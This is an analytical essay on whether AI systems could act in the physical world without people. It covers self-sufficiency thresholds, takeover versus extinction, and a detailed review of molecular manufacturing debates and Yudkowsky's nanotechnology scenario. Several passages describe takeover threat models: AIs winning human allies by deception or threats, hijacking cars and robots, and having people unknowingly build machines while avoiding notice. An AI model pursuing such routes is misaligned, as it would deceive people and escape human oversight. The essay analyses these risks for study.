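# Can AI act in the physical world without people, and how far must it experiment first?

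## What it would mean for an AI to act without people

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that runs on chips in a data centre. By itself, it has almost no physical effect beyond using electricity and producing heat. To do anything else in the physical world, it needs a person who acts on its words or a machine that responds to its signals.

Many accounts of AI catastrophe assume that a sufficiently advanced system could do without human workers, either by running robots or by inventing a much more powerful way of making things. People who agree about much else in AI disagree about this. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, debated it with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026). Their estimates of when it might come true are decades apart. The assumption raises the questions of whether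 AI could do the physical work at all without people, and how much trial and error in the physical world it would need first.

### Three routes from software to matter

The simplest way for an AI to act in the physical world is through people. Firms routinely order parts from suppliers they have never visited, and an AI with an e-mail account and some money could do the same. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met, so it is unclear that control requires a physical presence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky describes how an AI could earn money through research or trading on markets, and win human allies through deception, threats, or sincere promises to treat them well later.

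At its limit, this route leads to the arrangement Cotra and Lee discuss, in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and the AI uses its expertise to direct their physical work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* puts this kind of AI-directed labour before robot factories or nanotechnology, because it requires better thinking from the AI but no new hardware. It also requires people to cooperate, which Lee doubts they would do.

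A second route is through machines that already exist. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research institute RAND, points out that millions of cars, drones, and household and business robots already run on software, which an attacker might take over. Another RAND report adds the control systems of water and power supplies. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson therefore slightly overstate the case when, in announcing a new group for robot safety, they say that today's digital intelligence reaches the physical world "only through human hands". Still, each of these machines can do only what its makers built it to do, so a hijacked car can block a road but can't repair the charger it depends on.

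The remaining option is for the AI to design machines for itself, which Amodei says "powerful AI" could do "in theory". These might be familiar kinds of robots or microscopic machines. People or existing machines would have to build the first ones, so human workers would no longer be needed only at a later stage, if at all.

### One task, control, and survival

"Acting without people" can mean at least three different things, and arguments about AI often slide from one to another.

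The least demanding threshold is completing a single physical task without human hands. Lee's example is a delivery robot made by the company Starship, a box on wheels that carries lunch across a university campus. People still cook the lunch and maintain the robot. A machine can pass this threshold for one task, or for a thousand, while the activity around it still depends entirely on human labour.

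Cotra proposes a way to measure that dependence in a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She asks how far output in a whole sector of the economy would fall if every human were removed from it. Farming output would fall by 100 per cent, because the seed drills and combine harvesters would stand idle, and she thinks the same holds for every other major sector. She calls the point at which machines could first produce anything by themselves "adequacy". At "parity", removing the AI systems would slow a sector more than removing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. The sector that matters most here is what she calls AI production, which covers chips, the factories that make them, the firms that equip those factories, power plants, and everything else needed to build and run AI systems.

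A different threshold is for AI systems to hold power while people still do much of the physical work. Human rulers have always held power this way. Karnofsky calls the outcome "defeat", meaning that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of humanity. Of these, only killing everyone would remove the workforce. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, where misaligned means acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions. His definition does not require AIs to do the physical work themselves, and it excludes power they gain through deals with people that they mostly honour.

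The number of people an AI would need matters a great deal for this threshold, because if it fell to a few thousand or a few hundred, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could be enough. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI systems, and she would like somebody to map the whole chain and count them properly. She finds it plausible that a future AI population of reasonable size might need millions of bodies, only thousands of them human. Lee disagrees, partly because the work is spread across so many places. If a mine in Chile yields something the system can't do without, and robots can do 99 per cent of the work there, somebody still has to be on site for the remaining one per cent. The same is true of telephone poles, crawl spaces and logging sites all over the world, so the total number of people needed would still be large.

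The most demanding threshold is survival with no people at all.

### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra named and defined this last condition in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems, together with the physical infrastructure that supports them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She prefers this term to "artificial general intelligence", which is vague enough that people can argue over whether it already describes current systems, whereas hardly anybody would claim that current systems could survive without people.

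The definition of self-sufficiency covers what AI systems control as well as what they can do. An AI able to run every power station on Earth might still not be self-sufficient if people were running them. If those people died, the grid might fail before the AI could build and place the robots it needed.

Merely to stay switched on, such a population would have to maintain, repair and in the end replace its power supply, its chips and the buildings that house them. To grow, it could for a while squeeze more copies onto the same hardware by making its software more efficient. After that, if it still used something like present technology, it would have to:

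- mine high-purity quartz and other raw materials;
- turn the quartz into silicon wafers, and etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light;
- put up new data centres and new power sources;
- build and repair the robots that do all of this, including the robots that repair robots.

Cotra adds that, over longer periods, an AI would need to find substitutes when a material runs short, cope with the heat and pollution of its own industry, and guard against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

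*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of essays, tries to quantify this work. It uses the US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to model an economy that only reproduces itself, with chips and robots in place of workers. That economy has no waiters, teachers, lawyers or most makers of consumer goods, but it keeps construction, machinery, electrical equipment and computers. The series then breaks the remaining jobs into tasks. More than half of the labour requires no physical presence, because it either becomes unnecessary or consists of paperwork and coordination that a remote worker could do. Another 6 per cent is operating machines such as cranes and cars, and 8 per cent is inspecting things and reading instruments. The remaining 33 per cent requires movement and dexterity. Half of that manual work happens in factories and about a third outdoors.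 The rest is maintenance and repair, which the series ranks among the hardest work to automate because breakdowns follow no routine and often happen in cramped places.

These shares depend on how the series itself sorted tasks, and they measure how much labour each kind of task takes. They can be misleading about self-sufficiency. If machines could do 97 per cent of the work, but the missing 3 per cent included mending the pumps at a chip factory, the chain would still stop.

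An AI acting without people would also have to replace their know-how. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the fabs, because so much of the work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that workers never write down. Cotra replies that companies would probably have trained AI systems on those workers' tasks beforehand, because automating them would be profitable. Her second reply, which assumes a good deal of experimenting, is that a sufficiently capable AI could work out much of the rest by reading, trying things and learning from its failures.

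### Why extinction and takeover differ

Cotra links self-sufficiency to human extinction by arguing that an AI whose goals require it to keep running has to be self-sufficient before the last people die. Otherwise it would stop running too, though perhaps not immediately. A large enough stock of robots, chips and spare parts might keep it running for some years without people, but it would need to become self-sufficient before the stock wore out.

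Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, reaches a similar requirement in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) by listing four things an AI would need to do to wipe out humanity. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing for long enough, and be able to carry on without human support. The last is necessary, he argues, because there would still be survivors after society began to collapse, and the AI would have to keep acting against them. Even an AI with no interest in its own survival would therefore need to carry on without human support.

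An AI would not need to be self-sufficient to take over. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on people for key physical tasks. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might spare people because it wanted human allies for a transitional period. In notes he describes as low-effort and very speculative, he guesses that about 25 per cent of takeovers would lead to human extinction within 300 years. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to RAND, argues that an AI which had gained lasting control would be in no hurry, so it could have people do the building and become self-sufficient long after the takeover.

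If robots remain clumsy for thirty years, that matters directly for whether an AI could survive alone, but much less for whether it could hold power over people who do the work for it.

### A way around the supply chain

Everything on Cotra's list takes land, heavy equipment and time, and at present it takes people at nearly every step. Molecular manufacturing entered the debate because, if it worked, it would make most of the list unnecessary. The engineer K. Eric Drexler, who developed the idea in the 1980s, proposed making products by using machines to guide molecules into chosen positions. In ordinary chemistry, molecules react when they happen to collide in the right way. In mechanosynthesis, the central operation in Drexler's proposal, a device holds a reactive fragment and presses it against a chosen site, so that a chemical bond forms or breaks only there. A nanofactory would perform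 enormous numbers of these operations and build large objects from the results, including more nanofactories.

The number of devices does have to be enormous. One gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. A single device placing a million atoms per second would need about 1.6 billion years to assemble that gram, while a trillion devices would need about fourteen hours. Nobody could build a trillion devices one by one. But if each device could help make another, one would become a trillion after forty doublings, which is why self-copying is so important to the proposal.

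A nanofactory that ran on common chemicals would appeal to an AI without human workers because it could in principle replace the mine, the wafer plant, the fab and the robot factory. The AI would need people only until the first nanofactory worked. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, based a well-known takeover scenario on this idea. Cotra does not rule out a broader version, in which AI systems in a data centre might direct people and robots in laboratory research until they had small, partly biological machines that copied themselves, and so "leapfrog" the industrial stack. She and Lee agree that this would be a separate path from humanoid robots. They disagree about how quickly systems much more intelligent than any human could discover such new technology, and Lee thinks it could take decades.

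### How many experiments?

That disagreement is largely about experiments. Call one pass of designing an experiment, running it and learning from the result a round. If a project takes *N* rounds, each with some thinking time and some laboratory time, and an AI thinks *s* times as fast as a person, then the whole project takes roughly

*N* × (thinking time ÷ *s* + laboratory time).

Amodei supposes that powerful AI would work at 10 to 100 times human speed, but he adds that the response time of the physical world may limit it. Under the formula, a project of fifty rounds, each with a week of thought and a week in the laboratory, would take people a hundred weeks. An AI that thought a hundred times faster would cut each week of thought to under two hours, but it would still need about fifty-one weeks because the laboratory work would take as long as before. Thinking even faster would save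 at most another half a week.

An AI could save time by making each experiment faster, or by running many at once when the design of one does not depend on the result of another. It could also need fewer experiments, if it predicted results well enough to skip most of them. Much of the dispute over molecular manufacturing is about this last possibility, because hardly any part of a nanofactory exists to be tested and improved. Developing robots would also take rounds of experiments, but of a more familiar kind. *The AI Industrial Explosion* predicts that an AI would build several designs, put them to work, see where they fail and improve them, during a build-up that would take years anyway. It classes this work as engineering rather than new science.

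The number of rounds of experiments also affects how long an AI would need people. Until it had machines that could run a laboratory unaided, people would have to prepare the samples and fix the instruments, and each extra round would give them another chance to notice what they were helping to build.

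## Calculations: could machines build things molecule by molecule?

Nobody has built a nanofactory, so the case for one rests almost entirely on calculation. Drexler made that case in a journal paper in 1981, a popular book in 1986 and a technical book in 1992. His best-informed critics accept much of the physics, but they doubt that his calculations cover everything that could go wrong, or that anyone knows how to get from today's chemistry to the machines he describes.

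### Designing proteins without predicting them

In *Molecular engineering* (1981), Drexler started from the molecular machines in living cells, such as the ribosome, which builds proteins by joining amino acids in the order that a gene specifies. He proposed that engineers could design new proteins, get bacteria to produce them, and use them as machine parts. Living things already contain examples of most of the parts a machine needs: collagen works as a cable, single chemical bonds can turn like bearings, and a rotary motor drives the tail of a bacterium. The parts could also assemble themselves, because molecules with matching surfaces stick together. The fifty-odd proteins of a bacterial ribosome, for example, will assemble themselves in a test tube.

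Protein machines would be the first generation. They would build a second generation from compact, strongly bonded materials by holding reactive molecules in place. The second generation could work without water and at temperatures that would destroy a protein.

The obvious obstacle in 1981 was that chemists couldn't predict how a protein would fold, and a protein's shape determines what it does. Drexler replied that an engineer only needs to find some proteins that fold predictably. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences. If only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, that would leave 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from. He also thought natural proteins were unusually hard to predict. Evolution only selects for reliable folding, so mutations erode a protein's stability until it is barely good enough. A designer can instead add bonds and electric charges until one shape is far more stable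 than the alternatives.

In a 1988 note, Drexler pointed to some early confirmation from alpha-4, a small protein that chemists had designed from scratch. Its folded shape was stable by 22 kilocalories per mole, against 4 to 9 for typical natural proteins of similar size. One small protein is a modest test, but it does show that chemists could design a protein while they still couldn't predict natural folds in general. It does not show that design can do without experiments, and Drexler never said it could. He asked only for useful proteins "in a reasonable number of attempts" and expected many designs to fail.

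Drexler concluded that a sceptic had to believe either that protein design would stay infeasible, that complex machines can't be made of proteins, or that protein machines couldn't build a second generation of machines. Researchers now design proteins routinely, and cells are full of protein machinery, so most of the later argument is about the second generation. The absence of diamond gears in organisms gives the sceptic little support. Drexler pointed out that no organism has bones of graphite composite either, because evolution can only reach what it can build in small steps.

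### The method and figures of *Nanosystems*

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) brought the idea of building things molecule by molecule to a wide public. It starts from the observation that coal and diamonds differ only in how their atoms are arranged. Its central device is the assembler, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) compares to an industrial robot that carries out mechanosynthesis. Drexler's best-known estimate is that an assembler system of a billion atoms, placing a million atoms per second, would copy itself in a thousand seconds. He also names "replicating assemblers and thinking machines" as threats to life on Earth.

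The detailed engineering is in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of Drexler's doctoral thesis at MIT. It begins by calculating how far small parts shake, how often reactions go wrong, and how much energy moving parts lose, then uses the results to design components and whole factories.

Its method extends the protein argument to machines. Where Drexler can't calculate a quantity exactly, he assumes a pessimistic value and looks for a design that would work anyway. Bridge builders similarly don't know the heaviest load a bridge will ever carry, so they assume a very heavy one and add steel. This makes rough models good enough, but the designs are clumsier than they need to be. It also restricts designers to structures that rough models describe well, so they might choose stiff, symmetrical parts even where a floppy molecule would work better. But a safety margin only protects against errors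 smaller than the margin, in quantities the designer thought to include.

Drexler's final system looks like a factory, with conveyors and computers, and he insists that it contains no "swarms" of roaming robots. No single machine in it can copy itself, but the factory as a whole can grow because, as Freitas and Merkle explain, its specialised devices together make all the parts for more devices of every kind.

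In a 2003 exchange of letters, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Drexler argued that building things molecule by molecule would be fast. An arm that is a million times shorter, with its tip moving at the same speed, can make a million times as many strokes per second, and a factory's output per kilogram rises by the same factor. He expected each device to perform about a million reactions per second. Molecules held against each other vibrate more than a trillion times per second, so even in a millionth of a second they would collide about a million times in the right position.

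The error rates are more demanding. Drexler expected a mature system to make one mistake in 10¹⁵ operations, whereas some cells copy DNA with about one error in 10¹¹ letters by checking for mistakes. He argued that machines could check for mistakes too. If one assembly step in 100,000 fails and inspection misses one faulty part in a million, only about one part in 10¹¹ is both faulty and accepted.

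His smallest self-copying design could work with much less accuracy. Freitas and Merkle describe it as a box about 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), with around 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, and say it could tolerate one error in 10⁸ operations. If each atom took one operation, roughly four copies in five would have no errors. Even at the mature rate, a gram of carbon would contain about 50 million misplaced atoms, so large products would need spare parts and designs that still work when some parts fail.

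*Nanosystems* estimates that a production system could double its own stock in under 10,000 seconds, a little less than three hours. At that rate, one device would become a trillion after forty doublings, in less than five days. Drexler expected this to need no human labour, and wrote in 1981 that production at the molecular scale could be completely automated.

### How much a held part shakes

All of these figures depend on the assumption that a machine can put a molecule where it is meant to go. At room temperature everything vibrates, and a molecular arm is so small that its vibration is large relative to the scale of the work. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* describes an arm about 100 nanometres long whose tip must stay within a small fraction of an atom's width of its target. We can check whether this is possible with a short calculation.

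Treat the tip as a weight on a spring. The stiffness of the spring, *k*ₛ, is the force needed to push the tip aside by a given distance. Heat gives the spring an average energy of ½*kT* in each direction, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A spring displaced by a distance *x* stores ½*k*ₛ*x*². Setting the two equal gives the typical displacement:

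σ = √(*kT* ÷ *k*ₛ)

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, *kT* is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, σ is 2 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, or 0.02 nanometres. A carbon-carbon bond in diamond is 0.154 nanometres long, so the tip typically strays by about an eighth of a bond length.

Thermal motion would make an arm built from a material a hundred times softer stray by 0.2 nanometres, more than a bond length, so it couldn't reliably target one atom rather than its neighbour. If the arm is stiff enough, thermal motion alone doesn't rule out placing molecules precisely.

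The typical displacement is only an average, though, and Drexler's error rates depend on the rare large ones. Suppose a reaction goes wrong whenever the tip is more than half a bond length off in one direction. At 10 newtons per metre, that would happen about once in 6,500 tries, so a 20-million-atom machine would contain around 3,000 mistakes. Reducing the rate to one in 10¹⁵ requires half a bond length to be about eight times σ, which means raising the stiffness to roughly 45 newtons per metre or keeping it at 10 and cooling to about 67 kelvin. Real reactions may tolerate more or less displacement than this crude rule assumes. Still, it shows that a typical displacement smaller than an atom can leave far too many errors, and that a moderately stiffer arm greatly reduces them.

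The calculation leaves out the rest of the machine. It assumes that the base of the arm stays still and that the temperature stays at 300 kelvin while machinery runs nearby. It also predicts only where the molecule will be, not what will happen chemically when it gets there.

### Smalley's fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes (hollow cages of carbon atoms), thought chemistry made it impossible for machines to build things molecule by molecule. In a 2001 article in Scientific American, he argued that a machine placing atoms one at a time would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms around the reaction site. There wouldn't be room for the fingers because they would also be made of atoms, a problem he called "fat fingers". He also argued that the atoms being placed would bond to the fingers and not come off, which he called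 "sticky fingers".

Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. A ribosome positions molecules so that they react at the right place, without gripping each atom separately. When two molecules react, most of their atoms stay attached to their neighbours, so nothing else has to hold them. This seems right, and it refutes the fingers argument as Smalley first put it. Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme or ribosome could do precise chemistry.

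But Smalley took Drexler to be proposing enzymes as parts of the machine, and asked where it would get them. He added that enzymes work only in water, so a machine that relied on them could never make steel or a silicon crystal. His claim about water was too strong. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of US nanotechnology research, mentions that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in a watery environment. Drexler had brought up enzymes to show that fingers were unnecessary, and his nanofactory contained no enzymes. He replied by describing its conveyors and computer control. Smalley, who had asked about chemistry, complained that Drexler had gone back to his "mechanical world".

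Smalley and Drexler did reach a real disagreement in their last letters. Smalley said that pushing two molecules together will usually produce some reaction, but seldom the one you want, because that reaction requires all the atoms involved to move together along a particular path. Drexler answered that if one set of conditions gives the wrong product, the designer can change the position, the reactants or the neighbouring atoms, or pick a different product. That works only if there are enough reliable reactions to choose from, and Smalley thought the list would be "very, very short".

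Neither of them showed how long the list was. Drexler had worked out candidates, one of which is diagrammed beside the letters Baum introduced. In it, a tool carries a small carbon fragment to a strained double bond, where the fragment inserts itself. The tool then twists by 90 degrees to break one of the bonds still holding the fragment, and pulls away to break the other. Ordinary chemistry in a flask can't twist a chosen molecule like this, and the twist makes the proposal more than what Smalley called "mushing" two objects together. But it was a design, and Smalley wanted evidence that such designs work. Recent experiments at the company CBN Nano Technologies, described in the essay *Mechanosynthesis*, now provide some evidence for a few simple reactions.

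The exchange ended with Smalley accusing Drexler and those around him of scaring children with stories about self-copying robots. Theirs is the best-known debate about molecular manufacturing, but other critics raised much more specific objections.

### Surfaces, friction and the rest of the machine

Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, accepted that nanoscale machines are possible, since cells contain them, but he had doubts about building them from tiny, rigid gears and shafts. In a 2004 Physics World article, summarised by The Kurzweil Library, he said this would be difficult because at that scale liquids behave as if they were extremely thick, heat keeps everything in constant motion (Brownian motion), and surfaces attract each other strongly.

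A nanofactory would avoid the first problem by working in a vacuum. The other two remain, and Jones turned them into detailed research questions in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, a post on his blog Soft Machines.

Jones was most worried about whether the parts would keep their shape. An atom at a surface has fewer neighbours than one inside a solid, so surface atoms often shift into a new arrangement, which physicists call reconstruction. A tiny gear is nearly all surface. Some small clusters of diamond have an outer layer more like graphite, and a gear that changed in this way might no longer fit its neighbour. Drexler's main defence is to cover the diamond with hydrogen atoms, which leaves the surface carbon with no unused bonds and makes it much less likely to rearrange. A part also doesn't need to have the most stable possible structure, as long as changing it would take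 enough energy. Jones accepted that this was possible, but wanted quantum-mechanical calculations for actual parts.

Jones thought *Nanosystems* had the right framework for thermal motion but had applied it to only one engineering design, the tip of a positioning arm. In the simulations he had seen, the software held the machine's supports fixed, whereas real supports would shake too. Freitas and Merkle partly answer this objection by applying the jitter formula to the wall of an assembler as well as its arm, but their calculation doesn't simulate a complete machine in which every part is moving.

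Jones's criticism bears most directly on Drexler's margins when it comes to friction. He said that where simulations of sliding surfaces allowed a direct comparison, the estimates in *Nanosystems* were "much too low". Because a nanofactory would contain an enormous area of sliding surface and run at high power, even modest friction could heat it up, making the parts shake more and their surfaces less stable. Freitas and Merkle reply that designers have worried about small parts sticking since Richard Feynman suggested running tiny bearings dry in 1959, and that later analyses found bearings with very low static friction should be feasible. But static friction is the force needed to start a part moving, so this doesn't settle Jones's question of how much energy is lost as heat once the part is moving fast. Running the machinery more slowly would reduce the heat but lengthen Drexler's copying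 times.

Two of the challenges concern components that had only been outlined. The electric motor in *Nanosystems* depends on electrons jumping across tiny gaps, and the current changes so sharply with the width of the gap that ordinary thermal motion could disrupt it. The factory also has to take in raw materials without letting in stray water or oxygen, which would react with exposed tools. Biological pumps select molecules well, but they are flexible and let some of the wrong ones through. Readers of the post suggested replacing the motor with a simpler electric actuator and using the kind of filters that industry already uses to purify gases. Those are sensible places to start, but an industrial gas filter isn't yet a design for a valve a few nanometres wide.

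The sixth challenge was to explain how to get from present technology to the finished system. Jones said in the comments that he would turn down a $50 million proposal to develop molecular manufacturing, but would offer $2 million for preliminary work on his questions. He thought the idea would probably fail, and that a few years of research could show where.

### Moriarty and Phoenix

The most technical of these arguments began with Robert Freitas's proposal for an experiment, which described how to make an extremely sharp diamond tool and use it to add carbon to a diamond surface. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who works with microscopes that move single atoms, wrote a detailed critique. Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology defended the idea, and Jones published their 56 pages of letters under the title *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*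 (2005).

Moriarty was much less dismissive than Smalley. He thought hydrogen-coated diamond a very plausible material and told IEEE Spectrum, in *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, that Drexler had made a "careful and clever" choice. But he rejected the inference that what works for one carefully chosen material would work for nearly all of them. A tool that adds single carbon atoms needs different chemistry from one that adds them in pairs, so a method that works for diamond can't simply be reused for another solid.

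Jones thought this left a dilemma, because keeping the basic operations simple pushes a designer towards one material, and no single material will do everything people want from a machine. In Foresight Institute's *mnt soft machines debate continues*, Christine Peterson, who co-founded the institute with Drexler, agreed that early systems would be very limited but said their range would widen over time. That range matters to an AI trying to replace its supply chain, because a machine that makes only diamond parts would still leave it needing chips, wiring and motors from somewhere else.

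Moriarty's other main objection concerned the shape of the tools. One reaction in *Nanosystems* uses two tools, held at right angles and aimed at points a few tenths of a nanometre apart, to remove a hydrogen atom. Moriarty argued that even tips with a radius of one nanometre would be too blunt for both to fit. This is a better version of the fat fingers problem because it concerns a particular reaction and gives a size. A reader defending Drexler replied that the reaction belonged to a mature technology, so the bluntness of existing tips didn't matter. Moriarty answered that the energy of each surface limits which shapes a tip can hold, whatever the technology, and that Drexler's diagram left out the structure supporting the tip. Moriarty's argument seems stronger here, because future tools would still need a stable arrangement of atoms with the required shape, and nobody had yet shown that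 one exists.

Phoenix had a broader view of what would count as progress, which included using an ordinary microscope tip as a molecular tool and building with larger, self-assembled blocks. Moriarty objected that this was no longer molecular manufacturing as Drexler had defined it. The technology might still be useful, but Drexler's figures wouldn't automatically apply to it.

Moriarty also noted that one of the proposed steps had succeeded in only 20 per cent of simulated attempts, far short of a reliability of one failure in 10⁸. Another reader asked whether a builder might need only a small set of reactions that each behave the same way at every site. If so, researchers could perfect the reactions one by one, and the work would grow with the number of reactions rather than the number of atoms in the product. Moriarty agreed that each added atom need not be a completely new process, but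 he warned that demonstrating one full cycle would not "open the flood gates".

The correspondence made him more sceptical of molecular manufacturing, but he and Freitas agreed to keep working together on the basic science and to submit any significant results, positive or negative, to a journal.

### Getting to the first machine

The US Congress had meanwhile asked for an official opinion on whether molecular self-assembly could be used for manufacturing, and the National Research Council committee widened the question to include Drexler's proposals. It found that his technical arguments used accepted scientific knowledge, and it named no physical law that his machines would break. But it could not say how fast, accurate or energy-efficient the machines would eventually be, or what range of reactions they could perform, because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas experimentally.

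The committee compared this kind of work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of rockets and to modern studies of space elevators. Drexler had made a similar comparison, to the studies of spaceflight that preceded Sputnik. The comparison is apt but doesn't favour either side much, because rockets reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, while nobody has built a space elevator.

The committee remarked that showing a structure would be stable "does not tell one how to build it". This is a more serious problem for anyone who hopes to go straight from a calculation to a factory. For example, the natural way to make the stiff arm in the jitter calculation would be with another arm like it, but the first one has to be made some other way.

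Drexler and his allies disagree about what that should be. Freitas favours the "hard" route, which starts with trying to do precise chemistry directly on diamond using scanning probe microscopes. Drexler has preferred the "soft" route since 1981. In his 2003 letters he proposed using self-assembly, perhaps with some help from microscopes, to make molecular machines that work in liquid, then using each generation to gain more control over the next. Open Philanthropy, a funder that looked into the field, lists Drexler and Jones among those who think the soft route more promising, and Moriarty as more enthusiastic about the hard one. So the disagreement over routes doesn't match the disagreement over whether the goal is achievable.

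The soft route's early products could be useful in medicine or computing even if no nanofactory ever follows. The difficulty is that protein and DNA machines, which work because they are flexible and surrounded by water, would at some point have to build rigid machines that need a vacuum. Jones considered the two environments completely incompatible and couldn't see how the change would happen. By 2014 his view had softened only slightly. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), it was still "completely unclear" to him how anyone would make the transition, but he couldn't rule it out on specific technical grounds.

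Supporters have tried to fill the gap with plans. Freitas and Merkle's *Nanofactory Roadmap* lists a 2008 proposal for a full development programme and two later surveys of the tools it would need, all of which they have since updated. Drexler has long argued that the work needs a single coordinated engineering effort, because scattered research projects won't produce parts that fit together. A capable AI might well be good at such coordination, but it would still have to find out which reactions work and which tips hold their shape. Drexler's safety margins allow for uncertainty about how a finished nanofactory would behave, but they don't cover the intermediate machines needed to build one. Nobody has designed most of these machines in detail, and each would have to work well enough to build the next.

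## Arguments: can reasoning replace experiments?

To build a nanofactory, an AI would have to get each intermediate machine right, either by testing versions of it or by reasoning beforehand about how it will behave. Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI could do most of this by reasoning. His critics answer that many facts can be learned only from experiments, which take time however intelligent the experimenter is. Both sides expect an AI to need some experiments, but they disagree about how many it would need and how long each would take.

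### Getting more from each observation

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a short story that makes an argument. It imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit of data per second. After seven weeks people have a grid of about four million bits, then nothing more for ten years. They work out that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space, and later grids let them infer the physics that moves those objects. The senders are slow and rather unintelligent, and they seem to be running our universe as a simulation. Humanity, which thinks far faster, gets access to their internet and builds nanomachines in their world within three of their days.

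Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a superintelligent AI in humanity's place and humans in the senders' place. He thinks even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. His best-known claim is that an ideal reasoner watching a webcam video of a falling apple would already be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. Such a reasoner adjusts its confidence in every hypothesis exactly as far as the evidence warrants.

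In theory, Yudkowsky writes, one extra bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, so *n* bits can at best pick out one possibility from 2ⁿ equally likely ones. Thirty-three bits would be enough to identify any one person alive, and the first grid in the story contains four million bits. He concedes that repeated information adds nothing, and that a bit provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. He would also bet, though not at very extreme odds, that even a superintelligence won't come close to this limit.

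Experiments play a larger role in the story than the line about the apple suggests. After seeing the third grid, the physicists have to make a major change to a theory that had fitted the first two. Before the humans act, they also read the senders' physics papers and learn more from the senders' experiments than the senders did. Yudkowsky argues that an AI could learn much more from each observation, including the ones people have already made.

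### The nanotechnology scenario

Yudkowsky (2008) applied this idea to AI in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. A later version appears in his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), which is on the website of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. In outline, the scenario needs five things to be true:

1. The AI can calculate which molecules would assemble themselves into a simple working machine.
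2. It can get people to make and combine them without knowing what they are for.
3. The crude first machines work well enough to build better ones.
4. After a few generations, the machines can copy themselves from common materials and no longer depend on human industry.
5. Nobody notices in time to stop it.

In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky imagined that this might take about a week once the AI could predict how proteins fold. A week leaves very little time for failed attempts, so the argument depends mainly on the first and third premises, though all five must be true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be a 33 per cent chance that all five were true.

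*AGI Ruin* also assumes that an AI could learn on problems it can practise often and then apply the skill to one it has hardly practised at all. The AI would have to do this because, as Yudkowsky accepts, training it on a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology would cost too much. This seems to conflict with his reason for expecting people to fail at making AI safe, which is that science usually depends on many tries and people won't get many here. He can reply that the AI would be much more intelligent than people and so need fewer tries, but the scenario then depends on how many fewer, which *AGI Ruin* does not estimate.

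### Is the scenario a lower bound?

Yudkowsky calls the scenario a "lower-bound model", not a prediction of how events would unfold. He uses nanotechnology because he thinks detailed analysis shows that it could do at least enough to overpower humanity, though a more intelligent planner might find something better. His general claim, as MIRI publishes it, is that a sufficiently capable AI with any reasonable way of influencing the world would not find it difficult to become independent of human infrastructure, and would take another route if one were blocked.

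He has often compared this to chess, where a beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict the moves. His book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), has a chapter called "We'd Lose". According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6*, the chapter also discusses the objection that even a superintelligence would need a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage.

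If Drexler's calculations are right, they give a lower bound on what a finished nanofactory could do, but not on how quickly anyone could develop one, because they don't estimate how many failures would come first. Yudkowsky's argument depends on both bounds, and the detailed analysis he refers to supports only the first.

The chess comparison has a similar weakness. We expect the grandmaster to win because grandmasters have beaten beginners many times, in a game whose rules are completely known. A chess program can also play millions of practice games without touching a board. We have no record of superintelligences developing new technology, and an AI couldn't practise chemistry this way unless it already had a reliable simulation.

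Even so, Yudkowsky is right that refuting one route doesn't refute the conclusion. It should lower our confidence somewhat, by an amount that depends on why the route failed. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five possible routes, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is then 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. Showing that one route fails lowers it only to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent.

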